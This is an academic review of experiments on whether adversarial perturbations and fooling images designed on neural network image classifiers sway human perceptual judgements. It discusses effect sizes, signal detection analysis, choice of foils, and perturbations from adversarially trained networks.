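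A few pictures had much stronger effects than the average. In a study by Elsayed and colleagues, two of seven people called an unaltered photograph of a dog a cat. All seven people who saw the perturbed version called it a cat, compared with one of six who saw the upside-down control. Four of six people called a perturbed picture of a spider a snake after a brief look, but none of 13 did after a long one. The team chose these pictures as illustrations, and results from such small groups are weak evidence about a typical picture.

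They concluded that the effect mostly vanishes when people have more time. Later data make that less certain. Veerabadran and colleagues gave about 50 online participants unlimited time to sort the cats and dogs. They misclassified 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of the controls. The gap of 4.6 points is at the lower end of the range for brief displays. The researchers acknowledged that covered-up parts of the animal could explain the gap. A pull towards the wrong category could also explain it, because the task offered only two answers. The error rate on the controls is surprisingly high for people with unlimited time, so some participants may not have been paying attention.

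### Pairs of pictures with unlimited time

In their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues showed participants two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions stayed on the screen until the participant chose one.

The team designed these perturbations on six networks and limited them to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Because people would take part on their own computers, the perturbations had to keep working under random rotations, shifts and changes of scale. Each participant answered 96 questions, plus eight with an obvious answer, such as whether an unaltered cat or an unaltered dog looked more like a cat. The task ended early for anyone who got one of the obvious questions wrong, or two in Experiment 4, and the researchers discarded their answers.

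| Experiment | The two versions | Participants | Average choice of the target (95% interval) | Remaining explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat perturbed to raise the networks' cat score, and the same cat perturbed to lower it | 389 | 53–55% | Sharpening or blurring |
| 3 | A photograph perturbed towards a wrong category, and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 55–57% | Visible distortion |
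| 4 | A photograph perturbed towards one wrong category, and the same photograph perturbed towards another | 389 | 55–57% | Different readings of an odd question |

Participants in Experiment 2 had the most natural question, since they only had to choose which of two cat pictures looked more like a cat. Others compared pictures of dogs, birds or bottles. However, a perturbation could raise the networks' cat score by sharpening the animal or lower it by blurring it. People would then choose the sharper picture without detecting anything specific to cats.

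Experiment 3 avoids much of that problem, because sharpening a photograph of an omelette does not make it look like a cat. The mirrored perturbation has the same size and statistics as the original. The left and right halves of a photograph tend to resemble each other more than the top and bottom do, so mirroring is a stricter control than turning the perturbation upside down. The original perturbation might still be easier to see, because it lines up with the picture. In a separate test, people did find the aligned versions more distorted, but perceived distortion did not explain their choices in Experiment 3.

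Experiment 4 used the same pair of pictures for two different questions. One version of a photograph might be perturbed towards "sheep" and the other towards "chair". In some blocks of trials participants chose the more sheep-like version, and in others the more chair-like one. Anyone who always chose the more distorted, sharper or more striking picture would be right for one question and wrong for the other, scoring 50% overall. So would anyone who always avoided the picture in which the perturbation hid more of the original object. People could therefore score above 50% only if their choices depended on the question.

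All four category pairs in Experiment 4 consisted of an animal and a manufactured object: sheep and chair, dog and bottle, cat and truck, elephant and clock. A general difference between animals and objects, such as more curved outlines or furrier texture, could therefore produce the bias without any features specific to a particular animal. The earlier false condition partly answers this concern, because people had to choose between cats and dogs, or between spiders and snakes. But that condition used a budget of 40 levels, and nobody has shown that people can make such fine distinctions at a budget of 2.

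In all three experiments, the bias was statistically reliable even at a budget of 2 levels, and it grew with the budget. Participants in Experiment 4 chose the target 52% of the time at 2 levels, which is 2 points above chance. If the bias grew in proportion to the budget, it would reach 16 points at the largest budget and average 7.5 points over all four. The measured average was between 5 and 7 points. Since the 2-point estimate is uncertain by about one point either way, the results fit both the proportional growth that the linear account predicts and somewhat slower growth.

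Veerabadran and colleagues also compared people with a network outside the group of six. Pictures that swayed this network more tended to sway people more, with correlations of 0.13 to 0.29 across the three experiments. The correlations are low partly because each pair of pictures received only about 24 answers, which made the data noisy. But they may overstate the agreement about individual pictures, because they appear to combine all four budgets, and both people and networks respond more strongly to larger perturbations.

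Other checks make a trivial explanation less likely. When the researchers shuffled the data, the effects disappeared. They also found no sign that a few unusual pictures caused the effects or that people were more sensitive to the most noticeable perturbations, although this doesn't rule out either possibility.

### Convolutional and self-attention networks

The ten networks in the 2018 study were all convolutional. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the picture and combines the results over many layers, a design inspired by the visual cortex. A self-attention network, or vision transformer, divides the picture into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. Researchers developed self-attention for language, without reference to the visual system. If people share the networks' vulnerability because the visual system is structured like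 a convolutional network, perturbations from convolutional networks should affect people more than perturbations from self-attention networks.

Veerabadran and colleagues trained both kinds of network on the same data, to almost the same ImageNet accuracy (86.3% and 86.6%), and repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each. People chose the target 51.5% of the time with perturbations from the convolutional network and 52.5% with those from the self-attention network. Both figures were reliably above chance, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.062).

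In Experiment 5, the researchers compared the two kinds of network. They used each kind to perturb the same photograph towards the same wrong category, with a budget of 16, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that category. People chose the self-attention version 60% to 63% of the time. The researchers suggested that self-attention networks represent pictures more as people do. In a test where an object's texture conflicted with its shape, these networks relied on shape modestly more often than the other kind (46.9% against 41.7%).

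Edges may explain some of this preference. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed informally that their perturbations often broke up or strengthened the edges of objects. In Experiment 5, an edge-detection program found more edges in the self-attention perturbations, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edges between the two versions. The two sets of pictures did not differ detectably in brightness or contrast.

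However, the direct comparison lacks the safeguard of Experiment 4. Both versions had the same target, so someone who preferred the picture with clearer structure would choose the self-attention version whatever the question. Researchers could test this by showing the same pairs and asking about an unrelated category. If people still preferred the self-attention version, the preference would have little to do with the target. The results do show that a network's perturbations can affect people even when its structure is unlike that of the visual cortex.

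### How small the effect is

At a budget of 2 levels, a network that had played no part in designing the perturbations preferred the target on 85.3% of trials, compared with 52% for people. Signal detection theory, a standard account of decisions based on uncertain evidence, provides a common scale for these figures. Suppose each picture in a pair gives an observer some amount of evidence for "cat", which varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1. The average for the picture perturbed towards "cat" is higher than the other by an amount $d'$, the observer's sensitivity. The observer chooses whichever picture gives more evidence. The difference between the two amounts has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the proportion of choices that match the perturbation is

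$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(P)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For people, $d'$ is 1.414 × 0.050, or about 0.07. For the network it is 1.414 × 1.049, or about 1.5, which is some twenty times as large. With a $d'$ of 0.07, the two distributions of evidence overlap by 97%; with 1.5, they overlap by 45%. (The network gives the same answer every time it receives the same pair, so its figure reflects variation between pictures, while the human figure also includes variation from one trial to the next.)

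Inattention explains little of this gap. Even if people had guessed on half of the trials, their answers on the other half would have matched the perturbation only 54% of the time, for a $d'$ of 0.14. Veerabadran and colleagues offer more basic explanations. People learn from richer experience than labeled photographs, use vision for many purposes besides naming objects, represent scenes as separate objects in depth, and have extensive feedback connections in the cortex. The experiments do not show which of these protects people.

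Such a small effect requires a large experiment. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 52% from 50%, with a 5% risk of a false positive, a researcher needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

independent trials. About 15 would be enough for the network's 85.3%. An experiment with 20 people and 100 trials each would miss a real human bias of 2 points more often than it found one, so a null result from a study of that size would mean little. Real experiments need more than 4,900 trials because answers from the same person, or about the same picture, are not fully independent.

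Experiment 4 was large enough to detect a small average bias. If each of the 389 participants answered 24 questions at each perturbation budget, they gave about 9,300 answers at the smallest budget. But with only 24 answers per person, chance alone would give individual scores a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so the data can't show whether nearly everyone has a slight bias or a few people have a strong one.

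Studies of individual differences usually collect more answers from fewer people. For example, *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) used 300 trials per participant to measure how people interpret images ambiguous between a duck and a rabbit. Even with 300 trials, researchers could reliably detect an adversarial bias in one person only if it reached about 8 percentage points. Similar arithmetic underlies the worry that an influence too weak to detect in any one person could still reliably affect a large population.

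### Why people can choose correctly while feeling that they are guessing

Forced choice can detect a bias even when participants feel that their choices are arbitrary, because they cannot answer "neither". Suppose someone looking at a vase will say that it looks like a cat only if the evidence for "cat" is at least three standard deviations above what the vase normally produces. A perturbation that adds 0.07 standard deviations would raise the rate of "cat" answers from 0.13% to 0.17%, which no realistic experiment could detect. When the person has to choose which of two vases looks more like a cat, this threshold no longer applies, and any difference in evidence can affect the choice.

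Early researchers explained such results with a fixed internal threshold, below which a person does not sense a stimulus at all. According to *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*, psychologists who study perception have since replaced that idea with signal detection theory, in which evidence can be arbitrarily weak.

People can guess better than they think. In a nineteenth-century experiment by Peirce and Jastrow, described in *New methods, old questions* (Jimenez, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), participants compared pressures on a finger and did better than chance even when they reported no awareness of a difference. Some researchers regard any performance above chance as a sign of awareness, while others call it unconscious perception if the person reports having perceived nothing. Self-reports are hard to interpret because "I saw nothing" may only mean that the person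 had less evidence than they require before claiming to have seen something.

*Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* (Peters and Lau, 2015) avoided relying on self-reports of this kind by asking people to compare their confidence in two decisions. Nine observers judged the tilt of a faint striped patch in two successive displays, one of which contained no patch, and bet on the judgement they felt more confident in. The order of the displays was random, so consistently favouring the first or the second would not improve their bets. When observers could judge the tilt better than chance, they also bet on the real patch more often than chance. Peters and Lau therefore found no evidence of perception without awareness. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, a later experiment with a similar method, tested tiny misalignments between lines and found inconclusive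 signs of unconscious perception when displays lasted about a millisecond or less.

These results suggest that participants who felt they were guessing may have had some faint awareness. But the betting method could hardly settle the question when perturbations are limited to 2 levels. Suppose people judge two pairs of pictures, one perturbed towards "cat" and "truck" and the other perturbed in ways unrelated to either. In a simple model, a person's confidence depends on how much the evidence from the two pictures in a pair differs. Even someone with perfect access to that evidence would bet on the "cat" and "truck" pair only 50.04% of the time, and detecting this difference from chance would take around 12 million trials.

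It would be more practical to collect a confidence rating with every answer and compare accuracy on the more and less confident halves of the trials. In the same model, someone with full access to the evidence would choose the target on 53.2% of the confident trials and 50.8% of the others. About 14,000 trials would be enough to detect that gap, and fewer would be needed with larger perturbations. Equal accuracy in both halves of a sufficiently large experiment would suggest that people had no insight into their choices. *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of the field, lists this as the zero-correlation criterion. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study of how well networks match human judgements, already collects confidence ratings in a two-choice task with 64 participants and 1,008 images.

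Confidence ratings would not reveal whether an answer was correct. *Perceptual confidence judgments reflect self-consistency* used after-effects to change how people perceived colours and orientations, and found that confidence followed what people reported perceiving, not what was on the screen. If a perturbation made someone see a cat, they might be as confident as someone looking at a real one. A confident answer would therefore be better evidence that perception had changed than an answer that felt like a guess.

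### What a forced answer leaves open

The perturbation influenced which of two vases people chose as more cat-like, but it rarely changed which object they recognised. When Veerabadran and colleagues showed people single pictures and asked them to classify each one, they made relatively few mistakes, even at a budget of 16 levels.

People might also reach the right answer by reasoning. At 16 levels, someone could notice a patch of fur-like texture on an omelette and conclude that it is the "cat" version. The researchers told participants to use their own perceptual judgement, but also said they would compare the answers with a machine's, so some participants may have tried to work out what a machine would choose. Such reasoning seems less likely at 2 levels, where the two versions look almost identical.

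An experiment would need more than one kind of question to separate these possibilities. People could first name the object freely, which would show whether the perturbation had changed what they recognised. They could also say whether the picture had been altered. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) used a survey of this kind with perturbation budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 levels. If people could not tell altered pictures from originals but still chose the target in a forced comparison, deliberate reasoning about visible texture would be an unlikely explanation for their choices.

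*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a task with ten category buttons and one marked "Cannot tell", which helps separate real recognition from lucky guesses. In a comparison of two nearly identical vases, though, people who felt their choice was arbitrary would probably press the "Cannot tell" button, and the experiment would lose the answers that contain the bias.

### Replication and newer models

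No independent group seems to have repeated Experiments 2 to 4. Veerabadran and colleagues have published their participants' answers, so others can check the analysis, but a replication with new people and pictures would be a stronger test. Consistent results across three designs and more than a thousand participants make a chance finding unlikely, but the effect could still depend on these particular pictures, these networks or this way of recruiting people. Later experiments with adversarially trained guide models found much stronger effects, but they used larger changes and different tasks, so they do not confirm the small bias at 2 levels.

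The guide models in these studies are also old by the standards of 2026. Many current systems are vision-language models, which take pictures and text together and answer in words. *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (2025) cites attacks designed on one such model that made others give a wrong answer the attacker had chosen. Nobody seems to have tested whether perturbations designed on a current vision-language model bias people more than perturbations designed on older classifiers do.

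Such models would also allow a fairer comparison between people and machines. The researchers worked out the older network's preference from its category scores, whereas people compared two pictures and answered a question. A vision-language model could receive the same pictures and question. If it chose the target much less often than 85.3% of the time, the difference in task would explain part of the gap between people and machines.

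## Experiments in which people guess the machine's label

The experiments on subtly altered photographs tested whether a perturbation influences people's own judgement. A second design shows people visibly strange pictures, many of them apparently meaningless patterns, and asks which label a machine gave each one. Using this design, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people picked the machine's label more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed those data, ran five new experiments, and concluded that agreement between people and the machine was weak and came mostly from educated guesses.

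### Fooling images and the guessing task

Zhou and Firestone tested a claim by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune that some "fooling images" are "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Fooling images, which Nguyen and colleagues published in 2015, are patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. An evolutionary algorithm makes them by changing a pattern at random, keeping the versions that raise the network's confidence in some label, and repeating the process. With indirect encoding, the algorithm changes a formula that draws the whole picture, which produces regular shapes that often repeat. With direct encoding, it changes individual pixels, and the result looks like television static.

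A fooling image has no original photograph and therefore no correct label. Someone who picks the machine's label has not made a mistake in Elsayed and colleagues' sense, so these images can't show that people are fooled. At most, they show that people and a network connect the same picture with the same word.

The 1,800 participants, recruited online, read about a machine that names pictures and sometimes "gives surprising answers". In most of the experiments their job was to guess its answer. Besides fooling images, they saw three kinds of altered picture:

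- handwritten digits with up to 14% of their pixels changed
- photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner
- computer models of objects with a misleading texture, such as an orange that a network took for a power drill from several angles

People who saw the digits could not give the answer that first came to mind and had to choose from the other nine.

| Images | Choices | Participants above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by guessing |
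|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Same 48 | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Same 48 | All 48 labels | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Same 48, with the question "What is this?" | All 48 labels | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| 8 static patterns | Which of the 8 matches a given label | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
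| 100 altered digits | The other nine digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| 22 photographs with a patch | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 106 three-dimensional objects | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

Zhou and Firestone reported the two "above chance" columns for every experiment. Dujmović and colleagues calculated most of the averages.

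The experiment in the second row checks the result in the first. People might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob only because bagels are golden, so Zhou and Firestone replaced the random label with the network's second choice, which for that image was "pretzel". Agreement fell by about 13 points but stayed above chance. Dujmović and colleagues doubt that this was a hard test. The network usually had more than 99% confidence in its first choice and almost none in its second, so the second choice may not have been the alternative that people would find most tempting.

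### Two ways to count agreement

A figure such as "88% of participants above chance" is the share of people who did better than guessing, not the share of images on which they agreed with the machine. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone who matched it at least twice, plus half of those who matched it exactly once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that blindfolded participants, guessing every label, would score roughly 45% on this measure, because about 26% would match at least twice and half of the 37% who matched exactly once would add another 18.5%. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the machine on half the images or more.

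Firestone peer-reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for *eLife*, which published the reviews. He compared the dispute to a trial of a diet that somebody has called totally ineffective. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, the diet is not totally ineffective, even if most lose only a pound. He also pointed out that a result of 88% is slightly more impressive against a baseline of 45% than against one of 50%. Both points are right, and they support the modest conclusion that the images are not "totally unrecognizable", but they do not show how closely people and networks agree.

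The ranking of the labels is more informative. When people could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was on average the ninth or tenth most popular. Random answers would have put it near the middle. If the 48 labels are typical of ImageNet's thousand, people would prefer about 170 other labels to the network's. Agreement also varied widely between pictures. Dujmović and colleagues found only one picture in the "What is this?" experiment for which most people chose the network's label, and that picture plainly resembled a chain-link fence.

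*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post that used the same public data, counted only participants whose own scores differed reliably from chance. These were 81% of participants in the first experiment, 31% in the second-choice experiment and 8% in the experiment with static. The 8% figure is less damaging than it looks, because each person gave only eight answers about the static and had to match the machine on at least half of them to be counted. The post's finding about the digits is more serious. Most people answered "8" whatever label the machine had given, so the small excess over chance in that experiment is poor evidence that people could tell which digit the machine had chosen.

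### How the other labels change the result

The wrong labels offered beside the machine's answer, called foils, can raise or lower agreement without any change to the picture. For example, one of the fooling images contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it a volcano. A participant who notices only the curve could rule out every label that doesn't fit it and guess among the rest, and would then agree with the network more often when fewer foils fit the curve.

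| Foils offered with "volcano" | Labels that fit an orange curve | Expected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter, missile, table lamp | All four | 25% |
| Spotlight, penguin, computer keyboard | Volcano, spotlight | 50% |
| Chain-link fence, penguin, computer keyboard | Volcano | 100% |

The participant sees the same thing each time, and it is never a volcano.

The first row contains the foils that Dujmović and colleagues used for this image in their Experiment 1. They took ten of the 48 fooling images and gave each one three foils that shared some visible feature with it. A second group of participants saw the same images with random foils. Average agreement was 28.5% with the matched foils and 49.8% with the random ones.

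Elimination alone could produce the higher figure. Suppose people always keep the machine's label, and each foil survives with probability $q$. With $m$ labels on offer, the expected agreement is

$$A = \frac{1-(1-q)^m}{mq}$$

For four labels and 49.8% agreement, $q$ is about 0.46, so people would only have to rule out slightly more than half of the random foils and guess among the remaining labels.

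The same model fits less well across Zhou and Firestone's experiments. Their 74.2% agreement with two labels requires a $q$ of about 0.52. With 48 labels, the same $q$ would leave a person with about 25 candidates and 4% agreement with the machine, but measured agreement was 10%. Some pictures must have narrowed the choice much further than others, as the chain-link fence clearly did.

Firestone objected that choosing foils by eye is close to "double-dipping", because the researchers picked labels that looked right to them and then found that they looked right to other people too. The objection is reasonable, since an experimenter who is free to search can find a better alternative to almost any label. Dujmović and colleagues answer that those better labels were among the network's thousand options, yet it still classified the image as "volcano" with more than 99% confidence. An experiment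 could avoid the dispute by drawing foils at random from all thousand labels and reporting how many of them people prefer to the network's label.

### Images that produced no agreement

In Experiment 2, Dujmović and colleagues changed the pictures and kept the foils random. Nguyen and colleagues had made five fooling images for each category. A group of 100 people picked the image in each set that looked most like its category and the one that looked least like it. New participants then labelled either the best or the worst images for ten categories. Their agreement with the network's labels was far above the 25% expected from guessing for the best images and reliably below it for the worst. Selecting the worst images was bound to lower agreement, but the network was equally confident about both sets, so its confidence did not depend on the features that made an image look more or less like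 its category to people.

Experiment 3 compared fooling images made for a network trained on ImageNet photographs with those made for a network trained on handwritten digits. Participants chose from ten labels. They agreed with the network on 26% of the ImageNet images, but on only slightly more than 10% of the indirectly encoded digit images. On directly encoded digit images, they did no better than guessing.

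For Experiment 4, the researchers made their own static by starting with random pixels and following the network's gradient until it was more than 99% confident in a chosen label. People saw three of these pictures beside five photographs of, for example, a robin, and had to choose which of the three contained a robin. They performed at chance overall, and not reliably better on any single picture. With Zhou and Firestone's static, people's agreement with the network had been 29%, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. However, an evolutionary algorithm had made those pictures, and a small object was often visible near the centre.

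Firestone accepted that Experiment 4 found no agreement and said he would attribute this to the limits of human eyesight. This is possible because the attack stopped as soon as the network was confident, so the pattern it added may have been faint compared with the surrounding random noise.

The reviewers also raised a problem that applies to any null result of this kind. If a second network also fails to recognise static made for the first, people's failure to recognise it is weak evidence about how people differ from networks. The draft they read had four new experiments, and the published paper adds a fifth to address this. Dujmović and colleagues searched 10,000 evolved images for ones that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way, and kept 20. With random foils, people again agreed with the networks more often than chance. With competitive foils, their agreement fell a little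 below 25%, although any two of the networks agreed more than 90% of the time.

Two design choices in Experiment 5 made people less likely to agree with the network. The first author removed pictures that looked like the category. The researchers also based the competitive foils on labels that 20 other people had suggested for the same pictures, so participants had to choose between the network's label and what people were already inclined to say. But neither choice explains why the networks agreed so closely on labels that had not occurred to people.

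The fifth experiment also tests Zhou and Firestone's "knowable noise" conjecture. They propose that attacks tend to produce images that people judge to resemble the target if the noise is visible, the image fools many systems under varied conditions, and the attacked system recognises objects about as well as people do. The above-chance result with random foils supports a weak version, in which the target only has to fit better than an arbitrary label. Experiment 4 is not a counterexample, because nobody selected its images for their ability to fool other networks.

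### Guessing a label without seeing the object

People can guess a machine's label without mistaking the pictured object for what the label names. In the photographs with a patch, the noise sometimes looks like a miniature version of the target. A participant could recognise a tiny milk can in the corner of a photograph of a subway train and correctly guess that the machine's label was "milk can", without any confusion about the train. In the digit task, participants were even told that their first impression was not the answer.

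In one experiment, Zhou and Firestone asked "What is this?" to check that their results did not depend on the guessing instructions. Agreement hardly changed (10.0% compared with 10.1%). But participants still had to choose one of 48 labels, so the new question did not make them more likely to report what they saw. They may have looked for the best-fitting label in both versions.

Zhou and Firestone themselves think it unlikely that people truly recognised most of the images. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, and a fooling image can likewise look more like a bagel than a baseball. A standard classifier's output can't represent this difference, because the classifier has to distribute its probability among the labels it has. On this reading, people are judging resemblance, and the network's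 answer may be less strange than it seems.

### Competence and performance

Firestone (2020) developed that idea in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one that rests on a surface. Poor hand control had hidden what they knew. Firestone argues that a network's bizarre answers may likewise come from the test conditions, and suggests three ways to make comparisons fairer: give machines human limits, such as blurry vision; give people machine limits, such as a fixed list of labels; or adapt the task to each.

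He treats the fooling-image experiments as a case of the second. In their own words, people would describe one pattern as grey bars on a swirling background, but the network has no label for that. When people have to use the network's labels, they become more likely to choose "crossword puzzle", the label the network assigns.

Fair tests can also confirm a difference between people and machines. Firestone gives the example of a task that involves judging whether two shapes in a simple drawing are the same. People learned one version of the task from six examples, while the best of the networks tested in 2018 stayed near chance after a million. Differences in eyesight or vocabulary could not explain the networks' failure, because the shapes were plain and people and networks had the same two answers to choose from.

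Dujmović and colleagues think that fooling images also reveal a real difference between people and networks, which often rely on features that people can see but ignore. A limited vocabulary may explain why a network says "volcano" instead of "orange curve", but it does not explain why the network strongly prefers "volcano" to "lighter" when people find the two labels about equally fitting. They also do not accept the limits of human eyesight as the main explanation, because networks fail even when an object changes colour or appears in an unusual pose, and people can easily see those changes.

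Zhou and Firestone reply that networks' high confidence may itself be misleading, because a group of people could also look highly confident if one treated their answers as votes and put them through a softmax. That is true, but the result would depend on how strongly the votes were scaled first, and the human data don't determine that scale.

The disagreement is partly about which claim the data should support. Firestone says that he and Zhou never claimed that networks are good models of human vision, but they did write that their results imply "at least some meaningful degree of similarity" in the features that people and machines use. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), a post on the blog Error Statistics, argues that data support a claim of this kind only if the method could have shown it to be false. The experiments with random foils do poorly by this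 standard, because people would probably agree with the machine more often than chance on any picture with a distinctive colour or shape, whether or not the network had used that feature.

Dujmović and colleagues limit their conclusion to current networks trained on collections such as ImageNet. They say that training on images closer to human visual experience, or using a different architecture, might make the networks' answers more like people's.

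## Altered images from adversarially trained networks that change what people report

Gaziv and colleagues kept the usual architecture and photographs and changed only how they trained the model used to design the perturbations. When that model was adversarially trained, most people no longer chose the animal in the original photograph, although it was among the options. Perturbations of the same size from a network with standard training had almost no effect.

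### A nine-way choice that included the right answer

The guide models were all versions of ResNet50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. One was a standard network, and the other three were adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The photographs came from nine groups of ImageNet categories: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. For each photograph, Gaziv and colleagues made one untargeted perturbation and eight targeted ones, one for each of the other groups. Most comparisons used perturbations with lengths up to 30, ten times the training budget of the network that worked best.

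The 119 online participants saw one picture at a time for 200 milliseconds, in the centre of the screen and without a mask. After a short blank, nine labelled buttons appeared in a ring, in a new order on each trial, and participants could take as long as they liked to choose. Some trials showed a plain circle or triangle instead. Errors on those trials gave each person's lapse rate $\gamma$, the share of trials on which the person answered at random. The researchers then corrected the observed rate $\hat p$ of any answer:

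$$p = \frac{\hat p - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

The average lapse rate was 4.9%, so the correction is small. It turns a raw rate of 57.6% into 60%.

Untargeted perturbations of length 30 from the network trained with a budget of 3 made people report something other than the original category about 90% of the time. Random noise of the same length raised errors only from 11.6% to 13.4%, which is within the margin of error, according to the supplement to the published version of the paper, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

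Targeted perturbations of that length led people to choose the target about 60% of the time. People got unaltered photographs wrong 11.6% of the time, so if those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong answers, they would choose each one about 1.5% of the time. This is a better baseline than the 11% expected from guessing, because people can see the picture. By this estimate, the perturbation made people about forty times as likely to answer "crab" for a photograph of a dog.

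Gaziv and colleagues also blended photographs with pictures of the target category. Blends within a budget of 30, which is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, did not change people's answers. The researchers estimated that blending would need a length of about 47 for people to choose the target 10% of the time. Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 reached that rate at a length of 9.

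People and networks still did not match completely. Perturbations had to be about twice as large to change people's answers as often as those of a second network of the same kind.

### Viewing time, other photographs and mixed targets

Longer viewing did not reduce the effect. When the researchers repeated the untargeted experiment at a length of 20 with displays from 17 to 800 milliseconds, the effect was about the same at 800 milliseconds as at 200. In the experiments by Elsayed and colleagues, by contrast, people with unlimited time generally recovered the original label.

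The targeted effect also survived a change of starting picture:

| Starting picture | People who chose the target |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 60% |
| Photographs of the same nine categories from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet, social media and a phone | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The last two figures are weaker evidence than they look. An arbitrary snapshot may not show any of the nine animals, and noise shows none, so there may be no correct answer for people to reject. A faint hint of a crab is then enough to make "crab" the best guess, as with fooling images. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge that images grown from noise often look unconvincing for some of the targets. The 51% figure is better evidence that the method works beyond ImageNet, because those pictures did show one of the nine animals.

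The team also tested nine new target animals, including koalas, octopuses and zebras. They averaged the guide model's internal activity over 60 pictures of each animal, then altered the starting picture to bring its activity closer to that average, so they didn't need to train a new classifier. People still chose the intended animal well above chance, though less often than with the original nine.

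Another experiment altered images to suggest two categories at once, such as frog and bird. Participants could give only one answer, so perfect success would have meant half the answers for each target. The results fell short of that, but answers often went to both targets. The networks tended to merge features of the two animals instead of placing them side by side. Combinations of three categories were much harder to achieve within the budget.

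### Why resistant networks make better guides

Networks trained to resist perturbations are better at producing ones that affect people, probably because attacks on them have to change different features. An attack on a standard network only has to reverse the faint, non-robust patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. An adversarially trained network relies less on those patterns, so the attack has to build up features that survive small changes. Many of these, such as eyes, shells and fur, are features that people use too.

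In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), images given large perturbations designed on adversarially trained networks often looked like examples of the wrong category. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, described the usual result with a standard network as a grainy version of the original. They also found images that resembled the target category when they used randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over many noisy copies of a picture, so the effect does not seem to depend specifically on adversarial training. Both papers described how the images looked, while Gaziv and colleagues measured what people reported. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) adds that perturbations from adversarially trained models have to be larger but transfer reliably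 to other models.

Perturbations from the network trained with a budget of 3 were much more effective at changing what people reported than those from the network trained with a budget of 1. Raising the budget to 10 gave about the same results for targeted perturbations and somewhat worse results for untargeted ones. A possible explanation is that too much adversarial training can make a network insensitive to changes that matter to people, and therefore a poor guide for altering what they see. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) altered images until people gave them a new label, and found that networks more resistant to ordinary attacks tended to match people's new labels less often.

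Adversarial training does not make a network categorise images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* found that resistant classifiers still disagree with people more than people disagree with one another. But adversarial training does produce perturbations that affect the human visual system. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) have since used the approach to alter the activity of chosen neurons.

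### How large a change of length 30 is

The table puts the experiments on one scale by treating every picture as 224 by 224 pixels. At that size, a change with a length of 30, spread evenly, alters each pixel value by about 20 levels out of 255. Where researchers limited the change to each value, the table gives the largest length that limit allows.

| Task | Typical change per value | L2 length | Effect on people |
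|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more cat-like of two versions | 2 levels | 3 | Chose the target 52% of the time |
| Wichmann and Geirhos's banana and crocodile | 2.5 levels | 4 | They predict no such change of answer |
| Name one of nine animals | 6 levels | 9 | Target answers reached 10% |
| Name the object in a single picture | 16 levels | 24 | Few errors |
| Name one of nine animals | 20 levels | 30 | Target answers reached 60% |
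| Name one of two animals after a brief, masked view | 32 levels | 49 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with a flipped perturbation |

The nine-animal rows come from Gaziv and colleagues' network trained with a budget of 3. The strongest perturbations in these rows are about ten times as long as the smallest that Veerabadran and colleagues used. But length alone does not explain the results, because the perturbations in the bottom row could be even longer and had a much smaller effect.

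Gaziv and colleagues call a change of length 30 small because random noise of that length does not impair recognition. This standard is lenient, since people are very good at ignoring noise. A change of the same length could also shift a ninth of the picture by about 60 levels and leave the rest alone, which is enough to draw clearly visible grey lines over a photograph.

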